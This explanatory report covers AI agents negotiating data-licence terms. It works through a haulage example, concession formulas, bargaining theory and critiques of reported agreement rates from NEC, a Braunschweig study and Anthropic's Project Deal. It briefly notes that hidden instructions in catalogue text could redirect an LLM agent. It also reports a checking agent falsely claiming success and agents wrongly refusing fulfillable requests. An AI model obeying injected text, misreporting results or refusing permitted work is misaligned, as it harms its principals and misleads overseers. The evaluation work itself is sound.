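With a connector like this one, only the provider can introduce new terms, and only by publishing them. Two agents can still bargain, but they have to do it outside the connector, such as over a direct link. When they settle on eighteen months for €49,000, the haulier publishes those terms as a new offer and the buyer requests it without changes. The connectors then move directly from request to agreement.

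The haulier should use the access policy to show the new offer only to this buyer. Otherwise every participant who can read the catalogue can see the concession and ask for it too. The haulier should also create a separate offer and leave the old one unchanged. In Lee and Lee's test, a request that quoted an old offer received the new, wider terms. An offer's identifier therefore does not guarantee its contents, so the buyer's agent should keep a copy of the full text it accepted.

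The haulier therefore makes its real concession when it publishes an offer, because any buyer who can see the published policy may be able to obtain an agreement on those terms. If the haulier's agent has permission to publish, the code that enforces the haulier's hard limits has to check each policy before it enters the connector, not just the agent's bargaining messages.

The haulier can avoid much of the back-and-forth by publishing several packages upfront, for example twelve months for €40,000, eighteen months for €49,000, and a licence that includes model training for €160,000. The buyer's agent then picks the one that suits it best. Anyone can work out from these prices that an extra month costs €1,500, which reveals something about the haulier's preferences, but the prices need not reveal the lowest amount the haulier would take. However, the haulier has to guess which combinations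 buyers will want.

### A language model that chooses among published offers

*Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* describes a system from the Technical University of Braunschweig that gives some idea of how well a language model can make that choice. A user types a request in ordinary language. One agent fetches the providers' catalogues and compares the offers with the user's location, budget, intended use and type of organisation. It then selects an offer and starts the connector's negotiation. Another agent checks the choice against the provider's policy and confirms that the user received what they asked for.

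The researchers call this negotiation, but they describe no step in which the agent proposes different terms. The system therefore works within the connector's limit. It could help a buyer choose from the haulier's three packages, but it would not request a fourth.

The test data space had one consumer and three providers with 30 datasets between them. Some datasets were irrelevant, and others were traps that contained the right data under terms the user could not meet. In three of the five test cases, only one provider was suitable. In another, two were suitable and the agent had to choose the cheaper one. In the last, no offer was suitable and the agent had to refuse. The researchers varied the wording of the request and how much work followed the download, which gave 60 combinations. They ran each combination ten times.

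The system, which used a small Mistral model on local machines, succeeded in 88.7% of the 600 runs. Wording made a large difference:

| Style of request | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Technical | 98% |
| Expert | 96% |
| Casual | 72% |

One casual request began "Get me those digit pics", which left the agent to find out the budget and the intended use. The answers to its questions came from a fixed script, and the agent often gave up when they did not help. A real user could have explained, so the 72% figure may be too pessimistic. The result still supports giving an agent a mandate with explicit values rather than a casual request.

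Most mistakes were refusals of requests the agent should have fulfilled. None of the 120 impossible requests led to a release of data. In the case that tested price, the agent once chose the more expensive of two suitable providers, which broke no policy but would have cost its principal money. In repeated runs, 23 of the 60 combinations sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so a company that sees such an agent work once has learned little about how often it will work.

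A second set of 600 runs varied only the consumer's location. The location met the provider's policy in 270 runs, and the system delivered and verified the data in 86% of them. In the other 330 runs, the system correctly delivered nothing, but the checking agent wrongly reported success in three. In one of these, the consumer was in Paris and the policy required Germany.

No data leaked in those cases because the provider's connector had already checked the consumer's signed credentials and refused. The absence of violations is therefore better evidence that the connector's checks worked than that the language model's judgement was sound. The checking agent also ran on the same model as the agents it checked, so it could easily repeat their mistakes.

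The haulier's offer is harder than anything in these tests because it includes time limits and permissions that conflict with prohibitions. The test policies had neither, and each condition had a single value. The researchers also assumed that everyone was honest. Their system passes catalogue text directly to the language model, so a dishonest provider could hide instructions in a dataset's description. A stronger model might interpret the policies better, but it would still need protection against hidden instructions.

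### Bargaining outside the connector

Companies that want real counter-offers need an additional layer. UPCAST, a European research project that develops add-ons for data markets, extends the negotiation to the usage policy, the price and the steps for processing the data. Negotiating the processing steps would be useful in haulage, where much of the disagreement is about what happens to the raw traces before anyone uses them. The two agents could agree on who calculates the hourly averages, when the raw positions are deleted and what the finished dataset costs.

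Another starting point is eNegotiation, a standard for bargaining between buyers and sellers of goods. It comes from UN/CEFACT, the United Nations body that develops standards for electronic trade. A common format for proposals would help the haulier deal with agents from many suppliers. But the terms of a goods sale mostly cover what arrives, when and at what price, while many of the haulier's most important terms govern what the buyer does with the data after receiving it. The agents would have to attach an ODRL policy to each proposal, or agree on how to translate the negotiated terms into one.

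The ban on training could also be lost in that translation. Before requesting the offer, each side should compare the published policy with the terms its agent accepted.

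## Converging on a package and a price

The protocol lets two agents exchange offers, but each agent still needs rules for what to offer next and when to accept. Neither has information about the other's limits. In a common approach, the agent scores each possible package and sets a target score that falls over time. It proposes packages that meet the current target and accepts any offer from the other side that also meets it.

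Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) set out the classic version of this negotiation in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*. They developed it for the telecoms company BT, where agents for sales, design, legal and other departments would bargain over the work needed to give a customer a quotation. The terms included price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking the agreement.

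### Scoring each package

Suppose the haulier and the buyer negotiate over a smaller licence than the one in the published offer, covering one depot's lorries for three months, so that the sums are lower. The haulier can supply road averages for every hour, every ten minutes or every minute, with or without the right to train models. Each company has privately estimated what each package would cost it or be worth to it:

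| Package | Haulier's cost | Buyer's value | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | €5,000 | €15,000 | €10,000 |
| Ten-minute | €10,000 | €30,000 | €20,000 |
| One-minute | €22,000 | €36,000 | €14,000 |
| Hourly, with training | €17,000 | €23,000 | €6,000 |
| Ten-minute, with training | €22,000 | €38,000 | €16,000 |
| One-minute, with training | €34,000 | €44,000 | €10,000 |

The joint gain is the buyer's value minus the haulier's cost, and the price only divides it between them. Ten-minute data without training rights is the best package because it gives the largest joint gain. Going from ten-minute to one-minute data adds €6,000 to the buyer's value but €12,000 to the haulier's cost, because finer data reveal more about the haulier's customers. Training rights are worth €8,000 to the buyer and cost the haulier €12,000, so they lower the joint gain by €4,000 at every level of detail.

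Both agents can score a deal in money. The haulier's score is the price minus its cost, and the buyer's is what the data is worth to it minus the price. Neither has another deal available, so each has a reservation value of zero. Any price between €10,000 and €30,000 for the ten-minute data leaves both companies better off.

When a principal cannot put every term in money, Faratin and colleagues' agent values an offer with a weighted sum. It scores each term between 0 and 1, multiplies each score by the term's importance weight, and adds up the results, with the weights summing to 1. This is easy to understand, but it assumes each term's value is independent of the others, which is often false for data. For example, Kuru, Aydogan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing Personal Data via Incentive-based Negotiation*, note that sharing a person's neighbourhood and email address together is riskier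 than sharing the neighbourhood alone. Their agents therefore estimate risk for whole bundles of data. When people negotiated with agents representing companies in an experiment, the preferences the researchers had elicited correlated closely with people's ratings of the offers.

### Finding the best package

Neither agent can see how the other scores the possible packages. In a companion paper, *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, Sierra, Faratin and Jennings note that software could calculate an efficient deal if both sides disclosed their scoring, but competitors have good reason not to.

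An agent can still search for one. The haulier's agent could price all six packages so that each would give it the same gain, say €10,000, and let the buyer's agent choose:

| Package | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | €15,000 | €0 |
| Ten-minute | €20,000 | €10,000 |
| One-minute | €32,000 | €4,000 |
| Hourly, with training | €27,000 | −€4,000 |
| Ten-minute, with training | €32,000 | €6,000 |
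| One-minute, with training | €44,000 | €0 |

The buyer's agent picks the ten-minute data because that gives the buyer the largest gain. The haulier's gain is fixed, so the package that is best for the buyer also has the largest joint gain.

Agents that bargain over each term separately can miss this package. They might split the difference on detail and then trade training rights for some other concession, without either noticing that training costs more than it is worth. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) avoids this by applying the falling target to the score of the whole package. The agent can then give way on one term and hold firm on another, as long as the total score meets the target.

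### The concession formula

Assume now that the agents have found the ten-minute package without training, and only the price remains. Assume also that each opens by demanding the whole €20,000 gain, so the haulier's agent asks for €30,000 and the buyer's offers €10,000. (In practice each would have to guess the other's limit, and might open well outside it.)

Faratin and colleagues let the agent's price depend on how much of its time has gone. In the clearer notation of the companion paper, lightly simplified, the rule is:

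```
buyer's price at time t    = min + α(t) × (max − min)
haulier's price at time t  = max − α(t) × (max − min)

α(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × (t / T)^(1/β)
```

- **t** is the time that has passed, here the number of rounds, and **T** is the agent's deadline.
- **min** and **max** are the ends of the agent's own price range. The buyer's reservation value is its max, and the haulier's is its min.
- **α(t)** is the share of that range the agent has conceded by time t. It reaches 1 at the deadline, when the agent offers its reservation value.
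- **κ** (kappa) is the share it concedes in its opening offer. At zero, the agent opens at the far end of its range. At 0.25, the buyer would open at €15,000.
- **β** (beta) sets the shape of the concession. At 1, the agent concedes the same amount each round.

An agent with β below 1, which negotiation researchers call "Boulware", holds out and then concedes quickly near the deadline. An agent with β above 1, a "conceder", gives away most of its range early. With κ = 0, an agent with β = 0.5 has conceded 1% of its range after one round of ten, while one with β = 2 has conceded about 32%.

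If β is 0.5, the exponent 1/β is 2, so the agent concedes with the square of time. These are the prices in the haulage trade when the haulier's agent concedes evenly and the buyer's either does the same or holds out:

| Round | Haulier asks | Buyer offers, β = 1 | Buyer offers, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €30,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| 2 | €26,000 | €14,000 | €10,800 |
| 4 | €22,000 | €18,000 | €13,200 |
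| 5 | €20,000 | €20,000 | €15,000 |
| 6 | €18,000 | – | €17,200 |
| 7 | €16,000 | – | €19,800 |

### Accepting an offer

Faratin and colleagues' agent accepts an offer that scores at least as well as the counter-offer it is about to send. If the haulier's agent is about to ask for €20,000 and the buyer's agent offers €20,000, the haulier's agent accepts, because its counter-offer would score no better. After its deadline, an agent rejects every offer.

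Suppose one agent proposes in each round, the other answers immediately, and a rejected offer lapses. If both concede evenly, they agree on €20,000 in round 5, and each company gains €10,000.

When the buyer's agent holds out, the two agents are still €800 apart in round 6. In round 7 the haulier's agent would take €16,000 and the buyer's agent would pay €19,800. Each would propose its own figure and the other would accept, so the price depends on which agent makes the proposal. Holding out therefore saves the buyer €4,000 if the haulier's agent proposes and €200 if the buyer's agent does, a difference that has nothing to do with the data.

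Sierra and colleagues assume a slightly different rule, in which an offer stays open until the other side counters it. The haulier's agent could then accept the buyer's round 6 offer of €17,200 in round 7, because it is more than the €16,000 the agent was about to request. The same costs, values and concession curves have now produced three prices. Anyone comparing two negotiating agents should check that both worked under the same rules about whose turn it is and when an offer lapses.

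The acceptance rule can also be too strict. An agent that keeps its demands high until late in the negotiation may refuse a good offer because its next demand is still higher, and the other side may then leave. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* compares acceptance rules across many bidding strategies and negotiation scenarios, and reports that its new rules outperformed the existing ones.

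An agent's price can depend on more than time. Faratin and colleagues also describe agents that concede less when more partners are negotiating with them, and agents that imitate the other side's concessions. A designer can combine these rules in a weighted average. If the haulier's time rule gives €22,000, its imitation rule gives €18,000, and the time rule counts three times as much, the agent asks for €21,000. Imitation protects an agent from a partner that never concedes, but two imitators might negotiate forever if nobody sets a time limit.

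### A wrong number in the mandate

Suppose someone at the haulage company types the cost of granting training rights as €2,000 instead of €12,000. The haulier's agent then calculates that ten-minute data with training rights costs €12,000 to supply. The buyer values that package at €38,000, so it appears to offer a joint gain of €26,000, the highest of the six packages.

The agents settle on this package. If each again opens by demanding the whole gain and concedes evenly, they meet in round 5 at €25,000. The haulier's agent records a gain of €13,000, but the package actually costs €22,000, so the haulier gains only €3,000. It would have gained €10,000 from the right package. Of the €7,000 difference, €3,000 goes to the buyer and €4,000 is lost because this package creates less value.

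In a worse case, the buyer's agent holds out as before, the two agents agree in round 7, and the haulier's agent makes the proposal, asking for €19,800. That is €2,200 less than the package costs. Checking the price against the reservation value would not stop the sale, because the check would use the same wrong figure.

The exchange of offers looks normal because the agents' offers met midway, in the same round as before, and each agent accepted an offer that met its target. Convergence shows that the terms satisfied the numbers each agent had. Whether the deal is good depends on whether those numbers were right, and somebody has to check them against something outside the negotiation, such as the haulier's own estimate of what it would lose if a rival's model learned its routes. Fast negotiations need this check too. The NEC and EverySense demonstration took roughly 80 seconds, according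 to the International Data Spaces Association, and would have been just as quick with a wrong cost in the mandate.

### Why some worthwhile trades fail

Sierra and colleagues prove that two agents bargaining over one term will agree if their acceptable ranges overlap, both concede over time, and they share a deadline. By the deadline, each agent has conceded to its reservation value, the worst value it will accept, so their offers must have crossed.

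Different deadlines can prevent a deal even when some prices would suit both companies. Suppose the haulier's agent has no information about the buyer's limit. It opens at €40,000, and its total reduction grows with the square of time until it reaches its minimum of €10,000 in round 10. The buyer has to decide by round 4, when its agent offers its maximum of €30,000. The haulier's agent has only come down to €35,200 by then, so the buyer leaves. The companies lose the €20,000 between their limits, which they could have shared.

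Better timing would have saved that deal, but it cannot prevent every failure. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under ordinary conditions, no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile trade. Their theorem applies to one seller and one buyer who take part voluntarily and receive no outside subsidy. Each knows its own price limit but only the likely range of the other's, and the ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a worthwhile trade exists.

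A procedure needs both sides' limits to find the worthwhile trades, but each side can gain by misstating its own. Suppose the haulier's managers tell their agent that the ten-minute data cost €14,000 rather than €10,000. If the buyer's agent concedes evenly, the two agents now reach a deal in round 6, at €20,400 if the haulier's agent proposes or €22,000 if the buyer's does. Both prices are better for the haulier than €20,000. But if the buyer values the data at only €12,000, the exaggeration prevents a trade that would have helped both companies. Using agents does not remove the temptation to misstate limits, because people still write the agents' mandates.

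Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated how much a pair must lose in a simple case, where the haulier's cost and the buyer's value are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and €40,000. The best possible procedure then completes a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least €10,000, which is true of 9 out of every 16 worthwhile trades. It still captures about 84% of the total gain, because the trades it loses are the less valuable ones.

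The theorem does not apply when everyone knows that a trade is worthwhile. If both companies knew that the haulier's cost never exceeds €12,000 and the buyer's value is never below €15,000, they could fix the price at €13,500 and trade every time. Data buyers and providers rarely know this much about each other's costs and values. A negotiation that ends without a deal therefore does not by itself show that either agent is faulty, even if an outsider can see that a deal was possible.

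### Why data are hard to price

The haulage example began with a table of costs and values. Filling in that table is probably the hardest part of the job, because data differ from most goods in two ways.

Bove, Totaro and Gervasi observe in *Data Network Game* that several organisations can use the same data at once. Unlike a lorry, the haulier's road averages are still there for it to use after it sells them. Copying them accounts for very little of the €10,000 cost. Most of it is an estimate of harm, such as losing a customer whose deliveries the data reveal, or losing later sales because the buyer has passed the data on. The second kind of harm depends on the usage policy and on whether the buyer obeys it, so the haulier can't work out its minimum price before it knows the terms.

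Because data can be copied, the haulier also has to decide how many buyers to have. Suppose two makers of route planners each value the ten-minute data at €30,000 if both have them, and at €45,000 if the other does not. If each licence costs the haulier €10,000 to supply, two ordinary licences create a joint gain of €40,000, and an exclusive licence creates only €35,000. But if the two buyers bid against each other for exclusivity, the price might approach €45,000 and leave the haulier with nearly all of that €35,000, whereas splitting the gain equally with each buyer under ordinary licences would bring it €20,000. *Bargaining over Data and Analytics* finds, in a more general model, that sellers sometimes prefer exclusive contracts even when exclusivity reduces the total value, and that weaker sellers can do better with non-exclusive ones. An agent that negotiates with one buyer at a time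 will not consider this choice unless its mandate includes exclusivity as a term.

The other difficulty, which the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, is that a buyer can't know what information is worth until it has the information, and by then it no longer needs to pay. So the map maker's €30,000 is a guess. If the depot's lorries mostly drive on motorways that the map maker's planner already handles well, the data might be worth €8,000, but the map maker's agent would still agree to €20,000.

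A sample helps, although the haulier may choose a week that makes the data look more useful than it is. The buyer could instead run its planner on the full data inside the haulier's systems and take away only a measure of how much its predictions improved. Or the two sides can make the price depend on results, as the design in MINiDM allows. This moves some of the risk back to the haulier, but the two companies may then disagree about how to measure the result.

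### Two designs built for data contracts

MINiDM multiplies the scores for each term, so it rates a lopsided package lower than Faratin and colleagues' weighted sum does. If two equally important terms score 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sum gives the package 0.5, the same as if both terms had scored 0.5, while MINiDM's formula gives it 0.3. This suits a provider that would not accept a disastrous privacy term at any ordinary price, but it makes agreement harder when the two sides want very different things.

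Gheisari and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods. In one, the provider makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the other, monotonic concession, each side gives way step by step and considers only the current state of the negotiation. They simulated one provider and one consumer with fixed preferences bargaining over a Portuguese bank's marketing data. They ran each experiment for 100 iterations, set limits of 50, 100 or 200 rounds, and varied how far the two sides' preferences overlapped.

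| Method | Agreement rate | Balance between the parties | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINiDM | Highest at 70–90% overlap; falls sharply at low overlap | Nearly equal at 90% overlap; favours the provider at low overlap | Slower than monotonic concession |
| Monotonic concession | In between | In between | Faster than MINiDM |
| Take-it-or-leave-it | Lowest, especially at 10–50% overlap | Strongly favours the provider | One step |

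The paper shows most of these results in charts without exact figures, so it is hard to tell how large the differences are. Its summary also credits MINiDM with better efficiency and shorter delays, which does not fit the finding that monotonic concession reached agreement in fewer rounds.

The fairness measure can rate an unequal deal as fair if one party's inputs are wrong. It divides the gap between the two parties' scores by the maximum score and subtracts the result from 1. In the haulage deal with the mistyped cost, both agents record a gain of €13,000, so the measure gives a perfect 1. With the haulier's true gain of €3,000, and the larger of the two gains as the maximum, it gives about 0.23.

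Gheisari and colleagues also argue mathematically that MINiDM's agents converge on a deal that neither side could improve for itself without making it worse for the other. Part of the argument infers convergence from offers staying within bounds and each change being limited, but these conditions do not guarantee a deal. For example, a haulier could start at €30,000 and lower its price by €2,000, then €1,000, then €500, halving the cut each time. It would concede in every round but never go below €26,000, so it would never reach a deal with a buyer who can pay at most €25,000.

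The study's more important limitation is that it leaves incomplete information to future work. The haulage trade is difficult because the limits are private, which is also why Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies.

*A game theory approach for negotiating in data marketplaces* (Gheisari, Salas and colleagues, 2026), presented at the SIGMOD database conference, later introduced a broader framework for two-party bargaining over several terms. A term can be a number, such as the price, an item in a hierarchy, as when one purpose is a narrower case of another, or a database query. The buyer could request "weekday averages on roads near ports", for example, and the agents could bargain over that selection rather than a fixed list of packages. They can also negotiate the privacy policy and terms of use.

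The agents follow either a greedy rule of thumb or one that makes concessions. Gheisari and colleagues tested the framework on bank marketing, gym workout and sensor data, again comparing it with monotonic concession and take-it-or-leave-it offers. They report higher agreement rates, higher scores for the parties, and a balance between the parties up to 49% better than the baselines.

Three datasets are better evidence than one, and negotiating over queries is an advance for a provider like the haulier, whose data can be divided in many ways. But "up to 49%" is the best result, not the typical one, and both baselines are simple. A stronger comparison would include an agent that uses the 1998 concession formula with a target for the whole package. The datasets are real, but they don't include a real provider's costs or a real buyer's budget. The haulier could use such a framework to find packages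 it would otherwise have missed, but it would still have to enter the €12,000 figure correctly itself.

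## Reading a reported agreement rate

A company that sells negotiating software will probably advertise how often and how quickly its agents reach agreement. For data-sharing terms, the most prominent figures come from a demonstration by the Japanese electronics and IT company NEC and EverySense Japan, which develops markets for data. Turkmayali reports that a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated data characteristics, sharing conditions and price without human intervention. They took about 80 seconds to agree and had an "automated agreement rate" of about 95%. The companies still had to conclude any binding contract. In an article two weeks earlier, Turkmayali described the pilots in IDSA's position paper, including this one, as "working in practice".

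NEC had already published the same two figures for negotiations about parts rather than data. When it launched a procurement service in December 2025, NEC (2025) reported a November 2024 trial in which its software adjusted delivery dates and quantities for about 1,300 parts. The automated agreement rate was 95%, and a negotiation took about 80 seconds instead of several hours or days.

### One set of figures, two descriptions

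More detail on the procurement work comes from Morinaga (森永, 2026), in *エージェント経済圏の勃興* ("The rise of the agent economy"), a slide deck by an NEC researcher. One slide gives results from an undated trial that closely match those in NEC's announcement, so it probably describes the same one. The two accounts compare as follows:

| | Procurement trial | Data-trade demonstration, as Turkmayali reports it |
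|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2024 | Not stated |
| Terms | Delivery dates and quantities | Data characteristics, sharing conditions, price |
| Number of negotiations | 140, if Morinaga's slide describes this trial | Not stated |
| Who used an agent | The buyer | Both sides |
| Whose goods or data | Parts for an NEC Group company | Not stated |
| Real money at stake | Apparently, since suppliers were adjusting deliveries | Not stated |
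| Outside checker | None named | None named |
| Negotiations without automated agreement | 7, outcome not stated | Not stated |

A separate trial on data trades may have happened to produce the same rounded figures. Or somebody may have taken the procurement figures as a general description of NEC's technology and attached them to the data demonstration. It is unclear from these accounts which happened.

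Some evidence supports the second explanation. In February 2026 Morinaga presented automated agreement on data-sharing terms as something NEC was working towards, with materials research as a possible use, and gave results only for procurement. NEC's product page, *Negotiation AI*, lists procurement and logistics as use cases. But Turkmayali attributes the figures directly to data trades, and the companies could have run a trial that Morinaga left out or that took place after February. The agreement rate for data trades is unknown without the number of data negotiations, which readers can look for in the position paper or, if it is not there, request from NEC.

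EverySense's earlier work also raises the question of how much the agents were free to negotiate. NEC, Hitachi and partners' *分野を超えてデータの発見と利用ができる仕組み「CADDE(ジャッデ)」のフィールド実証の実施* (2023), a release on field trials of a Japanese data-exchange system, describes a market that EverySense built for rights to use data. Each right came as a certificate with standardised conditions. The trial confirmed that the six participating companies could create, trade and exercise the certificates. If the later demonstration also used standard certificates, its agents had fewer terms to disagree about than the haulier's would.

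Neither account has much independent confirmation. NEC (2026) announced that the research firm Gartner had named its procurement work as a use case, but the announcement includes Gartner's notice that it does not endorse the products it describes. Deutsche Telekom calls the position paper's chapter on a German robotics project "our" case study, and its subsidiary T-Systems runs that project's data infrastructure. At least one of the paper's pilots was therefore reported by a company involved in it. This is normal in an industry paper, but it makes the pilots weaker evidence than an independent test.

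### The 140 procurement negotiations

Morinaga's slide lists 140 negotiations, of which 133 (95%) ended in automated agreement. NEC's announcement gives 1,300 parts, which a reader could mistake for the number of negotiations and so conclude that 65 ended without automated agreement. One negotiation may have covered several parts, or most of the parts may not have needed adjusting.

The slide divides the negotiations by product and by which side asked for the change:

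| Who started | Product | Automated agreements | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Peripherals | 3 of 3 | 33 seconds |
| Supplier | Electronic parts | 18 of 21 | 4 min 49 s |
| Buyer | Peripherals | 17 of 21 | 1 min 53 s |
| Buyer | Electronic parts | 95 of 95 | 38 seconds |
| All | All | 133 of 140 | 1 min 17 s |

One group contains more than two thirds of the negotiations, and all of those succeeded. In the other three groups combined, 38 out of 45 succeeded, or 84%. A company whose suppliers often ask for changes might therefore see a rate well below 95%, even with the same software and kinds of parts.

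The perfect score on three supplier-started negotiations is almost no evidence that the agent is reliable in them, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would score three out of three about half the time. For the whole trial, the usual margin of error puts the underlying rate between about 90% and 98%, assuming the 140 cases were independent. They may not have been if a few suppliers took part in most of them.

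Weighting the four average times by the number of agreements gives 81 seconds, not the slide's 77, so NEC may have averaged them in some other way. More importantly, it is unclear what the times measure. The slide describes negotiating software on the buyer's side only, so the supplier's side may have been a person. If so, that person had to read a proposal, check a production schedule and reply in an average of 38 seconds. The proposals may have been easy to accept with a click, or the times may exclude some of the waiting.

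NEC's definition fits this one-sided arrangement because it counts agreements reached without intervention by procurement personnel, who work for the buyer. The phrase in Turkmayali's account, "without human intervention", is a stronger claim because it also rules out intervention by the supplier's staff.

### What counts as an agreement

A plain agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in settled terms. NEC's automated agreement rate is narrower because it excludes deals that a buyer's employee had to help complete. The seven remaining cases could all have ended in deals after a person stepped in, or they could all have failed. Some could also have been correct refusals, for instance if a supplier couldn't make the parts any earlier.

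Morinaga's slide lists an automated rate of zero for ordinary negotiations between people, which is true by definition. The comparison with 95% shows how much work the software took over, but not whether it reached more or better deals than people would have.

Deal quality is the larger gap. An agent that accepts every offer has an agreement rate of 100%. Suppose 100 buyers approach the haulier, and 80 of them would pay more than the data cost it to supply. The other 20 would not, so the haulier should turn them away. It tries two agents. Each good deal brings it €10,000 on average and each bad one loses it €8,000:

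| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Good deals settled | 80 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Bad deals settled | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 76% |
| Haulier's total gain | €680,000 | €760,000 |

Agent B is worth €80,000 more to the haulier, although its agreement rate is 19 points lower. It also missed four good deals, which count the same as its 20 correct refusals in the agreement rate.

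A high agreement rate can even be a warning that agents are making bad deals. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's simple case, the buyer values the item more than the seller does in only half of all pairings, and the best possible procedure produces a trade in only about 28% of negotiations. If agents in that market agreed 95% of the time, at least 45 of every 100 negotiations would end in the sale of an item that the seller valued more than the buyer did.

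Nor does the rate show whether the agents kept to their mandates. The haulier's earlier deal with the mistyped training cost would count as an agreement, and so would a deal that broke a hard limit which nobody had put into code. A deal that the haulier's managers later refused to sign could count as well, since the agents had settled it. (In NEC (2019), a design for a negotiation testbed, people decide whether to conclude the contract after the agents find acceptable terms.)

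NEC says its negotiations ended under optimal conditions for both the supplier and itself, but its announcement gives no figures for either side's gain. A supplier may agree to an inconvenient date because it wants to keep a large customer. Although their simulated tests had limits, Gheisari and colleagues reported a measure of fairness as well as the agreement rate.

### From delivery dates to usage rights

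NEC's service searches for incoming orders whose dates or quantities need adjusting, so the two companies have already decided to trade with each other. If the negotiation doesn't produce a new date, they presumably still have the original order. The haulier and the map maker start without an agreement, and no deal is an ordinary outcome for them.

The agents also get their limits in different ways. According to NEC's product page, its software works out which conditions are non-negotiable and which are only desirable. This is plausible for deliveries, because a company's records show how many parts it has and when it will need more. The haulier has no comparable record of what it would lose if a buyer trained a model on its routes. An agent that had to infer this limit from past sales might set it far too low, which would raise its agreement rate.

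A negotiation counts as a success if both agents accept a ban on "training", even if their principals understand the ban differently. An order for 500 units on 12 June leaves little room for such a disagreement. The buyer also notices a missed delivery on the day and can correct the next order, whereas a breach of the haulier's training ban may stay hidden and is hard to undo.

Data sharing also has more terms to settle. Morinaga's list includes the choice of data, sample size, delivery date, period of use, purpose and price, and whether the recipient may take the data elsewhere, copy them or resell them. If each of these nine terms had three possible values, there would be 19,683 possible packages, compared with nine for a date and a quantity alone. Mistrust adds to the difficulty. Data Society Alliance's *データ利用権取引市場について* (2026) ("On the market for data usage rights"), which reports on simulated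 trades in Japan, lists several obstacles to data trading: providers worry about leaks and use beyond the agreed scope, users doubt the quality of the data, and the two have no shared idea of what data are worth.

Agents could still agree more often about data than about procurement. With more terms, they have more ways to trade one concession for another, and a provider whose data reveal little may accept almost any positive price because copying costs so little. Since the rate could be higher or lower, we can infer little about it from the procurement result, and measuring it requires a test that uses data licences.

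### Figures to ask for

Morinaga's slides list questions that users of such agents should ask, including whose evaluation to trust and whether it will hold in their own workplace. The slides also note the lack of a trusted evaluator and call for third-party inspection and certification. Until such an evaluator exists, a company that wants to buy a negotiating system has to get the evidence from the seller. NEC may have more evidence by now. AI News NQ Analysis' *NEC Introduces "NEC Procurement Negotiation AI Agent Service"* (2026), a machine-written summary and so a weak source, reports that NEC's group companies have used the service since April 2026. Several months of ordinary use would be more informative than 140 trial negotiations.

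The haulier should ask any seller for these figures:

- the number of negotiations started, including any that crashed or that somebody excluded from the results
- how many ended in terms settled by the agents alone, terms settled with a person's help, a refusal or a technical failure
- how many settled deals broke the principal's mandate, according to a check that did not rely on the agent's own report
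- how many refusals were correct, and how many lost a deal that both sides would have preferred to no deal
- each side's gain above its reservation value, with the worst deals shown as well as the average
- the same results separately for each kind of dataset and usage right, and for people, the seller's own agents and other companies' agents on the other side
- how many settled deals the principals then signed, changed or rejected, and how many they regretted or disputed a year later
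- who ran the test, whose data and money were at stake, and whether an outsider can inspect the logs

Counting wrongly refused deals requires knowing both sides' limits, which companies keep secret in real trades. The seller can either test with invented mandates, whose limits are all known, or have both companies disclose their limits to an independent evaluator after the negotiation. Testing with invented mandates is cheaper, but it misses the errors that managers make when they write real ones.

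The haulier should also check whether the sample is large enough, given the harm a violation could do. If none of 133 settled deals broke the mandate, the true rate of violations could still be a little over 2%. At 1,000 deals a year, that would be more than 20 violations. If even one of them could release the raw traces, the haulier needs a much larger test or a hard limit in code that blocks any deal that would release them.

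## Testing language-model negotiators

A company can also test a negotiating agent itself instead of relying on the seller's figures. Researchers have run several large tests in which language models bargained for opposing parties over household goods, books, leases and job offers. None of these tests involved a data licence, so the haulier can't use the results to estimate how often an agent would give away the right to train models. The haulier can still learn from them which faults to look for and how to find them.

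### Anthropic's office market

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell real belongings for 69 employees in San Francisco (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each employee got a $100 budget. The agents then advertised items on an office messaging channel, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language, without a negotiation protocol.

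The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. No agent asked its owner to approve a deal. Anthropic says this is not how it thinks companies should deploy agents. NDTV Profit, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is considering how often agents should seek human guidance.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two versions every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus versions led to real exchanges, and the employees did not know which. Because chance decided who got which model, the differences below probably come from the models and not from the people:

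| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the results for completed deals and prices are unlikely to be due to chance, but the last two results might be. The price differences are about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

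Anthropic reported that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, against $18.63 when both sides used Opus. The two groups did not buy the same items, so part of that $5.55 gap may reflect what they bought rather than Haiku being the weaker model. The $2.45 estimate is more reliable because it compares prices for the same item.

### Whether people noticed a weaker agent

The employees rated the fairness of each deal on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals negotiated by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

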